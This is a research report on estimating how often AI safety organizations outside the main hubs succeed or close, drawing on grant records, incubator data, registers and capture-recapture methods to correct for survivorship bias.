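*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* comes from a contractor who spent several weeks in spring 2026 on a more ambitious count for MATS, trying to find every AI safety organization and record its staff and annual spending. MATS owns the dataset, and the contractor expected it to publish a formal report later that year. The work relied almost entirely on public information, so it probably has some of the same gaps as McAleese's tables.

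The contractor found many websites that someone had started enthusiastically and then abandoned. A typical site had a statement about the importance of the problem, a call to action and a contact address, with no sign of later work. The decision whether to count these sites as organizations could affect a closure rate more than any other choice. An assessor who counts them all may find that most AI safety projects failed within weeks, while one who counts only groups that hired someone will miss many of the earliest failures.

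It is also easy to mistake a quiet group for an abandoned one. The contractor cited the Legal Safety Lab, which works in Europe and appears on the AISafety.com map, as an example of a group whose website looks abandoned. Someone then told the contractor that the group might still be working quietly, and an outsider could not have told from the website alone whether it was.

Staff numbers don't settle the question either. McAleese estimated that the China AI Safety and Development Association had ten staff. According to the contractor, it has no staff and almost no budget because it is a network of existing Chinese institutions, but it still represents them in international discussions. A count that required paid employees would miss it, along with Japan's volunteer groups.

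### How many known cases appear

As a small check on these lists, the comparison below looks at whether the nine non-hub cases with documented histories appear in either of McAleese's tables or among the current entries on the AISafety.com map in March 2026. Some of the missing groups may be in the map's graveyard, and AI Safety Tokyo may be on the site's separate page for local communities.

| Group | McAleese, 2025 | AISafety.com map, March 2026 |
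|---|---|---|
| RAISE, Netherlands | Missing | Missing |
| AI Safety Support, Australia | Missing | Listed as a resource |
| GoodAI, Prague | Listed as active | Missing |
| AI Roadmap Institute, Prague | Missing | Missing |
| CHERI, now Pivotal Research | Missing | Listed under its new name |
| Centre for Future Generations, Brussels | Missing | Listed |
| AI Safety Tokyo | Missing | Missing |
| AI Industry Foundation, Japan | Missing | Missing |
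| WhiteBox Research, Manila | Missing | Listed |

Of the nine organizations, McAleese's tables include only GoodAI, and they list it as active in a field it had left. Several of the others trained people or ran events, so he may not have meant to include them. The map includes four. Neither list includes RAISE, the AI Roadmap Institute or the AI Industry Foundation, the three that, as whole organizations, had closed, gone dormant or apparently ended in some other way.

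That is the pattern survivorship bias would produce, but nine cases are too few to show how strong it is. Some documentation of these nine survived, so they are probably easier to find than most failed groups. Name searches can also mislead. A search for RAISE on the map in March 2026 would have led to RAISEimpact, an unrelated management programme for AI safety organizations.

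## Results from following every funded project or founded organization

A funder's list of grants from 2019 includes every project it funded that year, even those whose websites are now gone. An assessor who starts from such a list already knows which projects existed and only has to find out what became of them.

In the invented example of 40 groups, an assessor who searched the web found only 21 and had no way of knowing that 19 were missing. With a list of all 40, the same searches would still find only 21, but the assessor would have to report the other 19 as unknown. The list also lets the assessor judge every project at the same age, for example two years after its grant, instead of comparing a ten-year-old institute with a group that opened last spring.

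Funders turn applicants away, so even a complete list of grants leaves out many attempts. A success rate based on that list covers only funded projects, but the funders' choices don't inflate it, because they made those choices before anyone knew the results.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked at 28 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He skipped five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and sorted the other 23 by outcome.

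| How the project turned out | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| As expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Less well than hoped | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Unsuccessful | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Too little information to tell | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| All evaluated grants | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere briefly searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and contacted few people, aiming for "80% of value in 20% of the time". He judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. A grant for a two-day workshop could therefore do "as expected" while producing far less than a grant for a year of research.

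One of the two evaluations Sempere published in detail concerns Robert Miles, who had lectured for RAISE and received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Before the grant his videos averaged about 20,000 views, while the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this "more successful than expected", but cautioned that the views matter mainly if they lead to new researchers, donors or wider social change. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the fund was not solely responsible for the results.

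Sempere put the overall success rate at 30 to 40 percent, which he found "intuitively disappointing". He doesn't show the calculation, and his table suggests a higher rate, since 11 of the 23 grants (48 percent) did at least as well as expected. Dividing the 11 by all 28 grants gives 39 percent, and doing the same with the money gives 33 percent. His range may come from these calculations, but they would count the skipped grants and those with very little information as failures.

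If Sempere had dropped the six grants with little information, he would have reported 11 successes out of 17, or 65 percent. An assessor who had found projects by searching the web would probably have reached a similar figure without noticing the omission. The share of all 23 grants that met expectations could be anywhere from 48 to 74 percent, depending on how the six turned out. The six were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest, so over a third of the money he reviewed went to projects whose results he could hardly see.

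At first Sempere was inclined to treat missing information as a sign of failure. After following up on some of the grants, he learned that certain projects had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess, though he doesn't say how many. This is direct evidence that a project can have real output even when a search finds nothing. Such a project would be even easier to mistake for a failure if the group wrote in Russian or Japanese.

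Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seem to have performed much better than the others. This favors cautious funding, although Sempere notes that paying only people with experience has costs too. He also thought that a success rate of 30 to 40 percent might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. One reader thought the results looked so good that the fund should have taken more. The table doesn't show who was right, because it would look the same if a single grant had produced nearly all the value.

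These figures also shouldn't be used as a success rate for non-hub organizations. Most of the grants went to individuals, including a researcher at Harvard and a doctoral student writing a thesis on AI alignment. A research grant to one person ends on schedule, whereas an organization has to keep raising money. Some projects had little to do with AI, such as a biosecurity meeting in the Bay Area. Commenters also pointed out that the fund had changed a lot between 2018 and 2021. A few projects did start outside the hubs, including a workshop on AI governance careers proposed by Alex Lintz and collaborators from an effective altruism group in Zurich. But Sempere kept most individual ratings private, partly because a wrong one could hurt the person concerned, so nobody can calculate a separate non-hub rate from the published review.

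Even the list of grants depends on which version an assessor uses. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) first announced 23 recommended grants for April, worth $923,150. *April 2019* (2019), the fund's official list for the same round, has 21 grantees and a total of $875,150, because private donors paid for the other two projects. One was a plan involving effective altruists in Russia to give maths olympiad medallists copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about scientific thinking. The official page names both projects below the list of grantees, but an assessor who copied only the list would miss them.

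### Kocherga after the 2021 review

Sempere's other detailed published evaluation covers Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in clearer reasoning. Its founder, Slava Matyukhin, thought it probably led some people into AI safety, though it was not an AI safety group itself. It is useful here because Sempere rated it on a known date and someone later asked what had happened to it.

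Matyukhin described Kocherga's first three years in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* (2018). The centre opened in September 2015 in a rented semi-basement, and he covered most of its losses with a stock bonus from his former employer, the internet company Yandex. Visitors paid by the minute, and events were included. By the summer of 2018 Kocherga held 40 to 50 public events a month and had taught more than 150 people in its courses. It was also losing $1,000 to $3,000 a month and had perhaps two or three months' cash left. Matyukhin thought it could break even within a few months, but he distrusted his forecast because he had been overconfident in each of the two previous years.

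The Long-Term Future Fund gave Matyukhin $50,000 in April 2019. When Sempere contacted him two years later, Matyukhin said the grant had kept Kocherga running until 2020, after which it became financially independent. It had moved online and was getting 100 to 120 registrations a week for its events. Sempere rated the grant "as successful as expected", but admitted that Kocherga was hard for a non-Russian to evaluate.

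Years later, a reader of the 2018 post asked whether Kocherga was still active, and Matyukhin said it was not. The physical space had closed during the pandemic, and the project had continued online for about two years. After the war in Ukraine began, he left the country, and Kocherga had been "mostly dead since then". A few months before his reply, the team had shut the remaining chats and archived the website. He thought a closing write-up would be nice but wasn't sure it would happen.

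| When an assessor checks | What there is to find | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | 40–50 events a month, little cash | Open, at risk |
| Mid-2021 | Online events with 100–120 registrations a week | Open |
| Between the founder's departure and the final shutdown | A few chats, little activity | Dormant |
| After the final shutdown | An archived website and a comment | Closed |

Sempere's 2021 rating and a status of "closed" today can both be right. He was judging whether a grant had achieved its purpose, and keeping a centre open for another year may have been worth $50,000 even if the centre didn't last. But Matyukhin had described the project as an "offline community hub", and by 2021 the offline part no longer existed, so a stricter assessor could have rated the grant lower at that point.

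Kocherga's closure is weak evidence about whether the idea works, because the pandemic and the war had very little to do with how well Kocherga taught its courses. The closure matters more to a funder deciding where to start the next centre, because in some places the founder may have to leave the country.

Several other grantees have also changed since their grants. The April 2019 list includes MIRI, which turned from technical research to advocacy in 2024, and Ought, which moved most of its staff to Elicit in 2023. An assessor could set two dates in advance, such as two and five years after each grant, and report each grantee's status at both. Kocherga would then count as open at two years and as dormant or closed at five.

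Matyukhin's 2018 replies to readers also describe a smaller failure that no list of grants would include. After a few meetups in 2016, five or six people formed a team to build an effective altruism movement in Russia. Some of them thought AI safety was the only cause that mattered and mostly wanted to study and eventually move abroad to work for an organization like MIRI. The team broke up because it lacked time, organizational capacity and a shared vision, and by 2018 several attempts to revive it had failed.

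### Charity and AI safety incubators

An incubator helps founders start organizations, so it knows exactly how many it has launched. Charity Entrepreneurship, which works mainly on global health and animal welfare, matches co-founders, trains them for two months and offers seed grants of $50,000 to $200,000. Its *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) covers 23 charities started in four years. Staff estimated that 40 percent were at least as cost-effective as the strongest charities in their fields, another 40 percent were in a "steady state", and 20 percent "have already shut down or might in the future".

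The middle group includes every charity in its first year, so it mixes modest performers with charities too new to judge. The last group mixes actual closures with forecasts. One reader called the success rates "implausibly good", noting that the charities were small and young and that the post was also advertising for applicants. Another asked whether the reasoning was circular, since the incubator picks ideas it estimates will do a lot of good and then uses similar estimates to conclude that they did. Charity Entrepreneurship agreed this was a real concern and argued that independent evaluators were the best solution.

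Ambitious Impact (AIM), which runs the incubator, has since launched more than 50 charities. AIM tells prospective donors in *Fund the next generation of the world's most effective charities* that "Around 20% of seed-stage charities close within two years." This figure is easier to use because it counts only closures and states the time period.

A closure rate of 20 percent in two years is about 11 percent a year, roughly ten times the 1.1 percent in McAleese's table of technical AI safety organizations. At 11 percent a year, the 277 organization-years in his table would have produced about 29 closures instead of three. The two sets differ in many ways, and the university research groups in his table may be less likely to close than a new charity. Most of his groups are also young, so youth doesn't explain much of the gap. The comparison makes it more likely that his table is missing a good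 number of closures, but we can't tell from it how many.

Ambitious Impact (AIM) also publishes material that gives a more favorable impression than its closure rate does. Its *Impact Review* collects updates that some of the charities wrote about themselves. Another page summarizes outside reviews of six of the more established charities, and AIM says there that about a quarter of the reviews it knows of are not public or never will be. AIM calls the list "more of a sample than a comprehensive summary", which is fair, but a donor who read only these two pages would learn little about the charities that closed.

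AIM's programme for business founders, Founding to Give, received more than 3,000 applications over two cohorts and selected 38 founders. They launched 24 startups and pledged to give effective charities half of any money they made from selling them. AIM then decided not to run another cohort so that it could concentrate on nonprofits. An assessor could easily record the programme as a failure, although the startups may do well without it. One reader expected the results to be clear in two to five years.

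Even if all 24 startups succeed, their record won't show what the programme added, because many of the founders might have started something without it. Before the programme began, the median founder estimated the chance of doing so within three years at about 65 to 75 percent. The record also won't show how an average applicant would have done, because there was only roughly one place for every 80 applications.

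The first cohort of Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organizations, is the closest match to the groups this report covers. Eleven organizations took part in its London programme in the winter of 2024/25, and several had already received initial funding when Catalyze introduced them. No later account of all eleven has turned up. Someone could produce one in a few days, since the names are public and nearly two years have passed.

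The answer would still be imprecise. If each of the eleven had a 20 percent chance of closing within two years, there would be a 9 percent chance that none would close, so a perfect record would be only moderate evidence that AI safety startups are less likely to close than AIM's charities. The assessor would also have to decide which ones count as non-hub, because the programme brought founders from all over the world to London. For example, a founder who had been running a project in Warsaw for a year is a different case from one who started in London that winter.

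### Training programmes and surveys of people in the field

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into research teams with a mentor for a few weeks. It reports that 130 people joined 26 projects in one edition. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* used surveys and tracked participants to estimate that 5 to 10 percent plausibly become researchers. That would be about 7 to 13 new researchers from an edition of 130 people.

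The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment. Holton and Yagudin also disclose that Arb's directors had attended the camp and that the organizers could comment before publication. These ties are a reason to suspect a generous estimate, but 5 to 10 percent seems low for a promotional figure. It may also be a good result. The camp quoted a preliminary finding that it creates one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding, and some of the other participants may have learned without a large commitment that research didn't suit them.

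Testimonials give a very different impression of the same programme. In the discussion of *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, someone at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, credits the camp with bringing them into the field and says several colleagues are alumni too. The commenter doubts that any other formal programme could have done the same for them. There is no reason to disbelieve this. If each edition produces around ten researchers, dozens of people will soon be able to say honestly that the camp changed their careers, while more than a thousand others went elsewhere.

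A survey of alumni falls between a testimonial and a complete follow-up. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses 123 replies to a 2025 survey of past participants in MATS, the research training programme. According to the analysis, respondents chose whether to reply and were "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni". Their answers are therefore more useful for learning what successful alumni valued than for estimating how many alumni succeeded. MATS could improve that estimate by looking up what the people who didn't reply are doing now.

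Surveys of people already working in AI safety can't provide a success rate. Suppose 30 out of 100 researchers say they entered the field through a fellowship. A funder can learn from this where researchers come from, but not how many people took part in the fellowships. The fellowships would look very effective if they had 40 participants, but not if they had 4,000.

No similar follow-up has turned up for a regional training programme in continental Europe or Asia. WhiteBox Research in Manila reported that 10 of 13 participants reached the research phase, but this is a completion rate. What the 13 did over the following years would be better evidence of the course's value, and a programme that small could find out by messaging each participant.

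### Closure rates in other sectors

Closure rates in other sectors can help an assessor judge whether a figure for AI safety groups is believable. Gammoh (2026) reports in *Charity Closures* that just over 3,600 charities left a charity register in 2025, or about 300 a month, while about 400 new ones joined each month.

The removal rate is the number of removals divided by the number of charities on the register, so 3,600 removals would be 3.6 percent of 100,000 charities but 1.8 percent of 200,000. A whole register also includes long-established charities, some with property or endowments, so its closure rate could be well below the rate for groups in their first few years.

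The long-running study of charities in Minneapolis and St Paul allows a better estimate of the closure rate because the researchers followed a fixed sample. Of its 229 charities, 39 closed, which is about 1.4 percent a year. The true rate may be a little higher, since some of the 35 charities that left the study for other reasons may have closed later.

| Organizations | Closures | Approximate rate per year | Main problem as a comparison |
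|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis and St Paul charities, from 1980 | 39 of 229 by 1994 | 1.4% | Already operating when the study began |
| AIM's seed-stage charities | About 20% within two years | 11% | Work on other causes, with trained founders |
| Technical AI safety groups in McAleese's table | 3 in 277 organization-years | 1.1% | Mostly found because they were still open |

McAleese's rate is close to the one for Minneapolis, so it would be plausible for established organizations, but it looks low when most of the groups are only a few years old. AIM's charities are a better comparison on age. Like many AI safety groups, they also depend on a first grant and then have to persuade someone else to fund them, a stage AIM calls a "valley of death". But AIM's founders have had two months of training and belong to a network of donors. A founder in Jakarta or Zagreb may have neither, which would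 probably make closure more likely.

Searches in 2026 found no closure rate for think tanks or new firms in Europe, and none for any of these sectors in Asia. Statistical offices probably have figures for firms, but an assessor should be careful when comparing them with AI safety groups. A new café closes when it has too few customers, but an AI safety group with plenty of participants can close because one funder turned it down. Official figures would also include many firms that failed within months, because firms have to register to do business. Think tanks would be a closer match for groups that work on policy, though a national think tank with a permanent office and a public subsidy has little in common with two people on a one-year grant.

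Until someone follows a cohort of groups outside the main hubs, AIM's 20 percent in two years is a better starting guess than 1 percent a year for a new group with paid staff. It would be a poor guess for volunteer groups, which don't need money for salaries.

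## Building a sample that includes failed projects

Nobody seems to have followed a cohort of AI safety groups founded outside the hubs, so a researcher who wants to know their success rate will have to assemble one. Much of the work is deciding what to count. If the researcher writes down those decisions before looking at any group's results, someone else can repeat the study and should get roughly the same list.

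### Rules to settle before the search

Suppose a researcher studies groups founded in continental Europe and Asia from 2019 to 2023, and records each group's status as of 31 December 2026. Every group would have had at least three years to succeed or fail. A group that closed in January 2027 would count as open, even if the researcher knew about the closure.

The founding date should be the earliest dated sign that a group was operating, not the date it registered. A group that registers in its third year has already survived two years. Similar groups that closed in their first or second year never registered, so a study that used registration dates would miss them.

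The study also needs to define an AI safety organization. One workable definition requires a stated aim of reducing serious harm from advanced AI, an identity separate from any single person, and at least one activity beyond announcing itself, such as a course, a paper or a public event. The last condition excludes the abandoned websites found in the count for MATS. The researcher could list those sites separately and report the closure rate with and without them.

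The most important rule is that a group should enter the sample only through a source written before its outcome was known, such as a grant award, a launch post or a 2021 copy of a directory. Annual reviews and post-mortems would bias the sample, because annual reviews come only from groups that are still operating and post-mortems come mostly from groups that are not.

Searching specifically for failures to correct for survivorship bias creates the opposite error, an estimated success rate that is too low. Suppose there were 10 successes and 30 failures, and old grant lists include half of each. A researcher using those lists finds 5 successes and 15 failures, and correctly estimates a success rate of 25 percent. If an appeal for post-mortems then brings in 10 more failures, the estimate falls to 17 percent (5 out of 30). Those extra cases belong on a supplementary list, where they can still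 help show how much the main sample missed.

### Where to find the groups

| Source | Groups it catches | Groups it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public grant databases | Funded projects, including ones that left no website | Unfunded projects and private grants |
| Crowdfunding pages | Projects that asked the public for money | Groups that needed no money or asked privately |
| Company and charity registers | Bodies that incorporated | Informal groups |
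| Archived copies of directories | Groups that someone listed at the time | Groups that came and went between copies |
| Launch announcements | New groups, with or without a grant | Groups that started quietly |
| Event programmes | Small groups whose members gave talks | Groups too new or too poor to send anyone |
| Local-language searches | Groups that never wrote in English | Groups that left nothing online |

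Grant databases are the best starting point, although a researcher can't treat each row as one project. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains that some entries group similar grants. The funder publishes the vast majority of its grants, with exceptions such as when publicity could endanger a grantee. Until mid-2025, it wrote short summaries of most grants, which make it easier to tell whether an earlier recipient worked on AI safety.

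Crowdfunding pages often contain dated plans that someone can check later. On its Manifund page about 2024, ORCG wrote that it was working out joint projects with other institutions, to begin in 2025. It also named six organizations it had collaborated with. These names are useful leads, but a group that has lasted is likely to mention others that have lasted, so the names should go on the supplementary list unless an older source confirms them.

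Archived copies of directories preserve entries that editors later remove. For example, *Funding*, a directory page of AI safety funders dated 19 March 2026, lists the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed that August. Infrequent copies can miss short-lived groups. If a researcher has one copy a year, a group that existed for six months has at most a 50 percent chance of appearing in one.

Searches in other languages need more than a literal translation of "AI safety". German and Chinese each use one word for both safety and security, so searching for the translated phrase returns a lot of material on cybersecurity. A native speaker who knows the field could suggest better terms and say where student groups in that country usually post. The researcher should save every query and record how many of the results someone read.

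### The Long-Term Future Fund's records

One of the most useful lists for this purpose comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose early grants Sempere reviewed. The fund, which no longer exists, announced on 11 August 2026 that it was closing, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* page.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026). Many other funders now support AI safety, and he and his colleagues had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants that excited him most, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, had also created legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds.

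About $3.7 million remained. The managers planned to give roughly $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, largely through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and the other $0.9 million to a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* gives late 2026 as the date of the old fund's final grant round. The new fund usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 for early-stage work, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

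The old grant records remain public for now. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* links to a legacy page for the fund. Lowe Lundin, who heads its replacement, writes in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that the new team will keep using the existing grants database. A copy of EA Funds' *Grants Database* from before the closure listed 1,591 grants made by all its funds between 2017 and 2025, downloadable as a spreadsheet. Neither Parikh nor Lundin promises to keep the old entries online permanently, so saving a dated copy now would be prudent. The database can be filtered by fund, date, grantee and size but not by country, so a researcher would have to look up where each organization started.

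The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, and some are missing from the public records. In a report on grants up to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 payments and wrote that 52 grantees had asked not to be included in public reports. That is about 16 percent of the payments, if each of the 52 received one. The fund also referred some projects to private donors, including two worth $120,000 in the round described in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), when it made 27 grants itself.

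Leaving out grantees who declined public reports is less harmful than leaving out failures would be. According to *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, EA Funds offered this choice on its application form, so most people presumably made it before they knew how their projects would go. Some had worried about future job prospects or did not want others to know that they were asking for help with their mental health. But groups doing confidential policy work may also be more likely to choose privacy, and they could succeed more or less often than groups that run courses.

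Annual accounts might fill part of the gap. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that Effective Ventures, the charity whose accounts then covered EA Funds, published a list of its grantees, except individuals and organizations that received less than £25,000. Another commenter could not find a large university grant there, so researchers would need to check the accounts against other sources.

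### Projects that no funder backed

A complete grant list would still omit every project that funders turned down. Bergal and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4 percent of all applications, counting those it rejected without a full review. The fund paid 327 grants, which implies at least roughly 870 applications and about 550 rejections in that period.

Rejected applications could add the groups that failed earliest to the sample. They could also help researchers estimate what would have happened without a grant. If some applicants just below the fund's cutoff started their groups anyway, a researcher could compare them with applicants just above it. But many of the 550 projects probably never began, and others may have found money elsewhere. The researcher would have to trace them and include only the ones that met the study's definition of an organization.

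Getting access to the applications would be difficult. The Long-Term Future Fund sent applications to Lightcone Commons only when applicants had agreed to share them with other funders, and that permission does not cover researchers. The fund's former staff could publish a table of applications by country, year and decision, without names, or email old applicants on a researcher's behalf. Neither closure announcement mentions what will happen to applications the fund rejected years ago, so it would be better to ask soon. A researcher could make the same request to Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which also supported work on global catastrophic risks and is also closing.

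Researchers can use launch posts to find volunteer groups that never applied for funding. The posts are public, so nobody has to negotiate access, but they only cover groups whose founders were confident enough to announce them. Researchers who use both launch posts and funding applications should record which source each group came from, because success rates may differ between the two.

### Registers in four countries

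Company and charity registers are more useful for checking what happened to a group than for finding it, since a registered name may not mention AI. The check only works if the register keeps an organization's entry after it dissolves. The Dutch, Japanese and Singaporean registers do this, although each omits some kinds of group.

The Dutch chamber of commerce, KVK, says that its extensive search still lists deregistered foundations and associations and marks them as removed. Searching by name is free. KVK's *What you need to know about the details in the Dutch Business Register* adds that a paid extract names an organization's officials, which could help trace the founder of a group whose website is gone. The register's information goes back to 1920, according to the European e-Justice Portal.

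Japan's National Tax Agency gives each registered corporation, including nonprofits, a permanent number. Its Japanese-language guide, *法人番号について* (2023), reproduces a rule that requires the agency to record a completed liquidation and its date in the public entry. Outsiders can use these data to list closed organizations, as the website *Decline of Religion* does for religious corporations, giving the date, the reason and any successor.

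The Japanese data are less helpful for finding people. On its *National Tax Agency* page, the company-data website OpenCorporates gives the register zero points for information on directors. According to Saga Prefecture's *内閣府 NPO法人ポータルサイト Q&A*, a separate Cabinet Office portal for nonprofits names each group's representative and includes its annual reports. But some local authorities publish this information on their own sites instead.

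Singapore's business registry, ACRA, publishes an annual list of the companies and limited liability partnerships it has removed, such as *Struck off entities* for 2025. ACRA's *Using Bizfile's search functions* (2025) explains that its free search, Bizfile, shows whether an organization is live. The company-data vendor Topograph reports that the listed status can also be "struck off" or "dissolved". ACRA's *Tools & resources* page offers more than 1.5 million records free for research.

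Anyone can consult the Czech commercial register, according to the European e-Justice Portal, but searches in 2026 did not show whether dissolved organizations remain listed.

| Country | Dissolved organizations searchable? | Groups likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes | Groups that never registered |
| Czech Republic | Not established | Associations, because the commercial register is for companies and cooperatives |
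| Japan | Yes | Unincorporated groups, unless their representative agrees to publication |
| Singapore | Yes | Clubs registered as societies, which have their own register |

A group's legal closing date can be much later than the end of its work. Kochi Prefecture describes the steps for closing a Japanese nonprofit. After the members vote to dissolve it, the group registers the decision and publishes a notice in the official gazette inviting creditors to come forward. It can register the end of the liquidation only after settling its debts. A group whose members stop meeting may take none of these steps and remain on the register for years. The researcher should therefore record the date of the last known activity separately from the legal date.

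### Merging duplicates and renamed groups

The same group may appear in a grant database under its founder's name, in a directory under an old name, and in a register under its legal name. Registration numbers help match these records. Japan's system gives each corporation only one number and publishes its earlier names and addresses, according to the National Tax Agency's *About Corporate Numbers*. For unregistered groups, the researcher has to compare people, dates, and web addresses.

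The sample should have a written rule for when a new name counts as a new organization. It is usually best to follow the people and their work, which would make CHERI and Pivotal Research one case, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the Transformative AI Fund two. Parikh says the old fund's track record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people, and he wanted a new name so that donors would judge the new team on its own results. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, similarly decided not to apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one.

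### Estimating how many groups the lists missed

Even a careful search will miss some groups. Capture–recapture estimates how many from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals such as fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half the fish in the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

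Suppose a researcher finds 30 defunct non-hub groups in old grant databases, and a colleague working separately finds 20 in event programmes. Nine groups are on both lists, so together they have found 41 groups. The grant databases contained 9 of the colleague's 20 groups, or 45 percent. If the databases also contained 45 percent of all defunct non-hub groups, the total would be about 67.

That simple calculation tends to come out too high when the lists are short. Statisticians often prefer the Chapman formula, in which n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of groups they share:

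estimated total = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here the formula gives (31 × 21) / 10 − 1, or about 64 defunct groups, so the researchers would have missed about 23. The estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of only nine. The usual 95 percent interval runs from about 41 to 87, so the researchers may have found nearly every group or fewer than half.

The formula assumes that a group's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Editors of AI safety directories often break this assumption by copying names from each other. Suppose an editor adds 10 more names from the first list to the second. The researchers have found no new groups, but the overlap rises to 19 and the estimate drops to 47. Differences in fame also lower the estimate, because well-known groups tend to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither.

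| Change to the example | List lengths | Shared | Groups found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 and 20 | 9 | 41 | 64 |
| An editor copies 10 names | 30 and 30 | 19 | 41 | 47 |
| The researchers miss two matches | 30 and 20 | 7 | 43 | 80 |
| They wrongly merge two pairs of groups | 30 and 20 | 11 | 39 | 53 |
| The lists cover mostly different languages | 30 and 20 | 4 | 46 | 129 |

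The table also shows why careful merging matters. If the researchers miss that two groups on one list appear on the other under new names, the estimate rises from 64 to 80.

The two published records of closures in AI safety show how the formula can mislead when used too casually. McAleese's technical table and the genealogy of AI safety each include three closures and share one, so the formula gives a total of seven. That estimate isn't meaningful, because the two authors were counting different things and the genealogy drew partly on McAleese's work.

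Some projects cannot appear on any list. If another 50 reading groups had met for a few months without applying for a grant or sending anyone to a conference, the two lists and the estimate of 64 would be the same. A third list from a different kind of source can help show whether the first two overlap too much, but it can't account for groups that left no trace. Researchers should describe the 64 as an estimate of the defunct groups that could have appeared in these sources.

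### Tracing what became of each group

Once the sample is fixed, the researcher should look up every group in the same sources, in the same order and with the same time limit, perhaps 90 minutes. Otherwise, the researcher will tend to stop after finding a group's impressive paper and keep digging when a group seems to have failed, which would produce better evidence about failures than about successes. Giving up quickly on groups whose websites are no longer updated would have the opposite effect.

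The rules should also define what each kind of evidence proves. A founder's statement or a closure notice is enough to record a closure. A register entry shows that a legal body ended, but its staff may have continued the work elsewhere. If the researcher finds no activity in the year before the study's end date, and nobody can confirm whether the group still exists, its status should be "unknown", not "closed". The researcher can then address the unknown cases openly in the analysis.

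Written sources will leave many gaps, so the next step is to ask the founders. The Minneapolis interviews showed that many former leaders will talk even years after a closure. Given how economists responded to partly completed forms, it is probably better to open with a short summary of what the researcher has already found than with a blank questionnaire. The message can ask for dates, results and what happened to the work afterwards.

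The researcher should ask founders of groups that are still open the same questions. If the researcher contacts only founders of closed groups, only they can mention unpublished work. The researcher could also ask everyone about other projects that stopped, but those names should go on the supplementary list because founders of open and closed groups may know different people.

### Consent and blind coding

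A founder may agree to give a project's dates but not to explain why it ended, or may agree to an interview but not to being named. The researcher should ask for consent to each of these separately and explain how long people have to change their minds. European data protection law can apply to facts about an identifiable person even if they come from a public register, so a university ethics committee should review the plan before the researcher contacts anyone.

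Someone may also ask the researcher to leave the whole group out. Founders of failed groups are probably more likely to ask this, so agreeing would bring survivorship bias back into the study. A reasonable compromise is to remove the name and details but keep the group in the totals, and to explain this in the first message. If a country has only one or two groups, the researcher could publish figures for a wider region.

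The last step is to decide which groups succeeded, and the raters should not know the study's hypothesis. A rater who expects groups outside the hubs to do badly might describe an eight-person course as small if it was in Manila but selective if it was in London. One person can prepare a file on each group's results, leaving out its name, city and current status, and two others can then rate each file independently. Leaving out the status prevents them from marking down good work because the group later closed.

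Coders will sometimes recognize a disguised group. Anyone who follows AI policy, for example, might recognize ORCG from its work on the EU's code of practice. Coders can note which groups they recognized, and the researcher can check whether leaving those groups out changes the result.

High agreement between coders means less when most groups fail, because much of it can happen by chance. Suppose two coders agree on 34 of 40 groups, or 85 percent, and each judges that 30 groups failed. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 25 groups. Their actual agreement is 9 groups above chance, out of a possible 15, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.6. If kappa is low, the definition of success is probably too vague. The safest way to find this out is to test the definition beforehand on groups outside the sample.

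## Estimating success from incomplete outcomes and comparing with hubs

Even a researcher who has assembled a full cohort and coded it carefully won't know how every group turned out, because some founders won't reply and some groups will be too young to judge. The known outcomes can still rule out many possible success rates.

### Worst-case bounds

The safest way to handle unknown outcomes is to calculate the success rate twice, counting every unknown group as a failure the first time and as a success the second time. If a cohort of N groups contains S known successes and U unknown outcomes, then:

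lowest possible rate = S / N

highest possible rate = (S + U) / N

The cohort's true rate lies between these two figures. The gap between them is U / N, the share of outcomes that are unknown.

Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund had 11 successes among 17 known outcomes, plus six unknown outcomes and five grants that he skipped.

| What the rate covers | Known outcomes only | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
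|---|---|---|---|
| 23 evaluated grants | 65% | 48% | 74% |
| All 28 grants | 65% | 39% | 79% |
| Money in the 23 grants | 63% | 41% | 76% |
| Money in all 28 grants | 63% | 33% | 81% |

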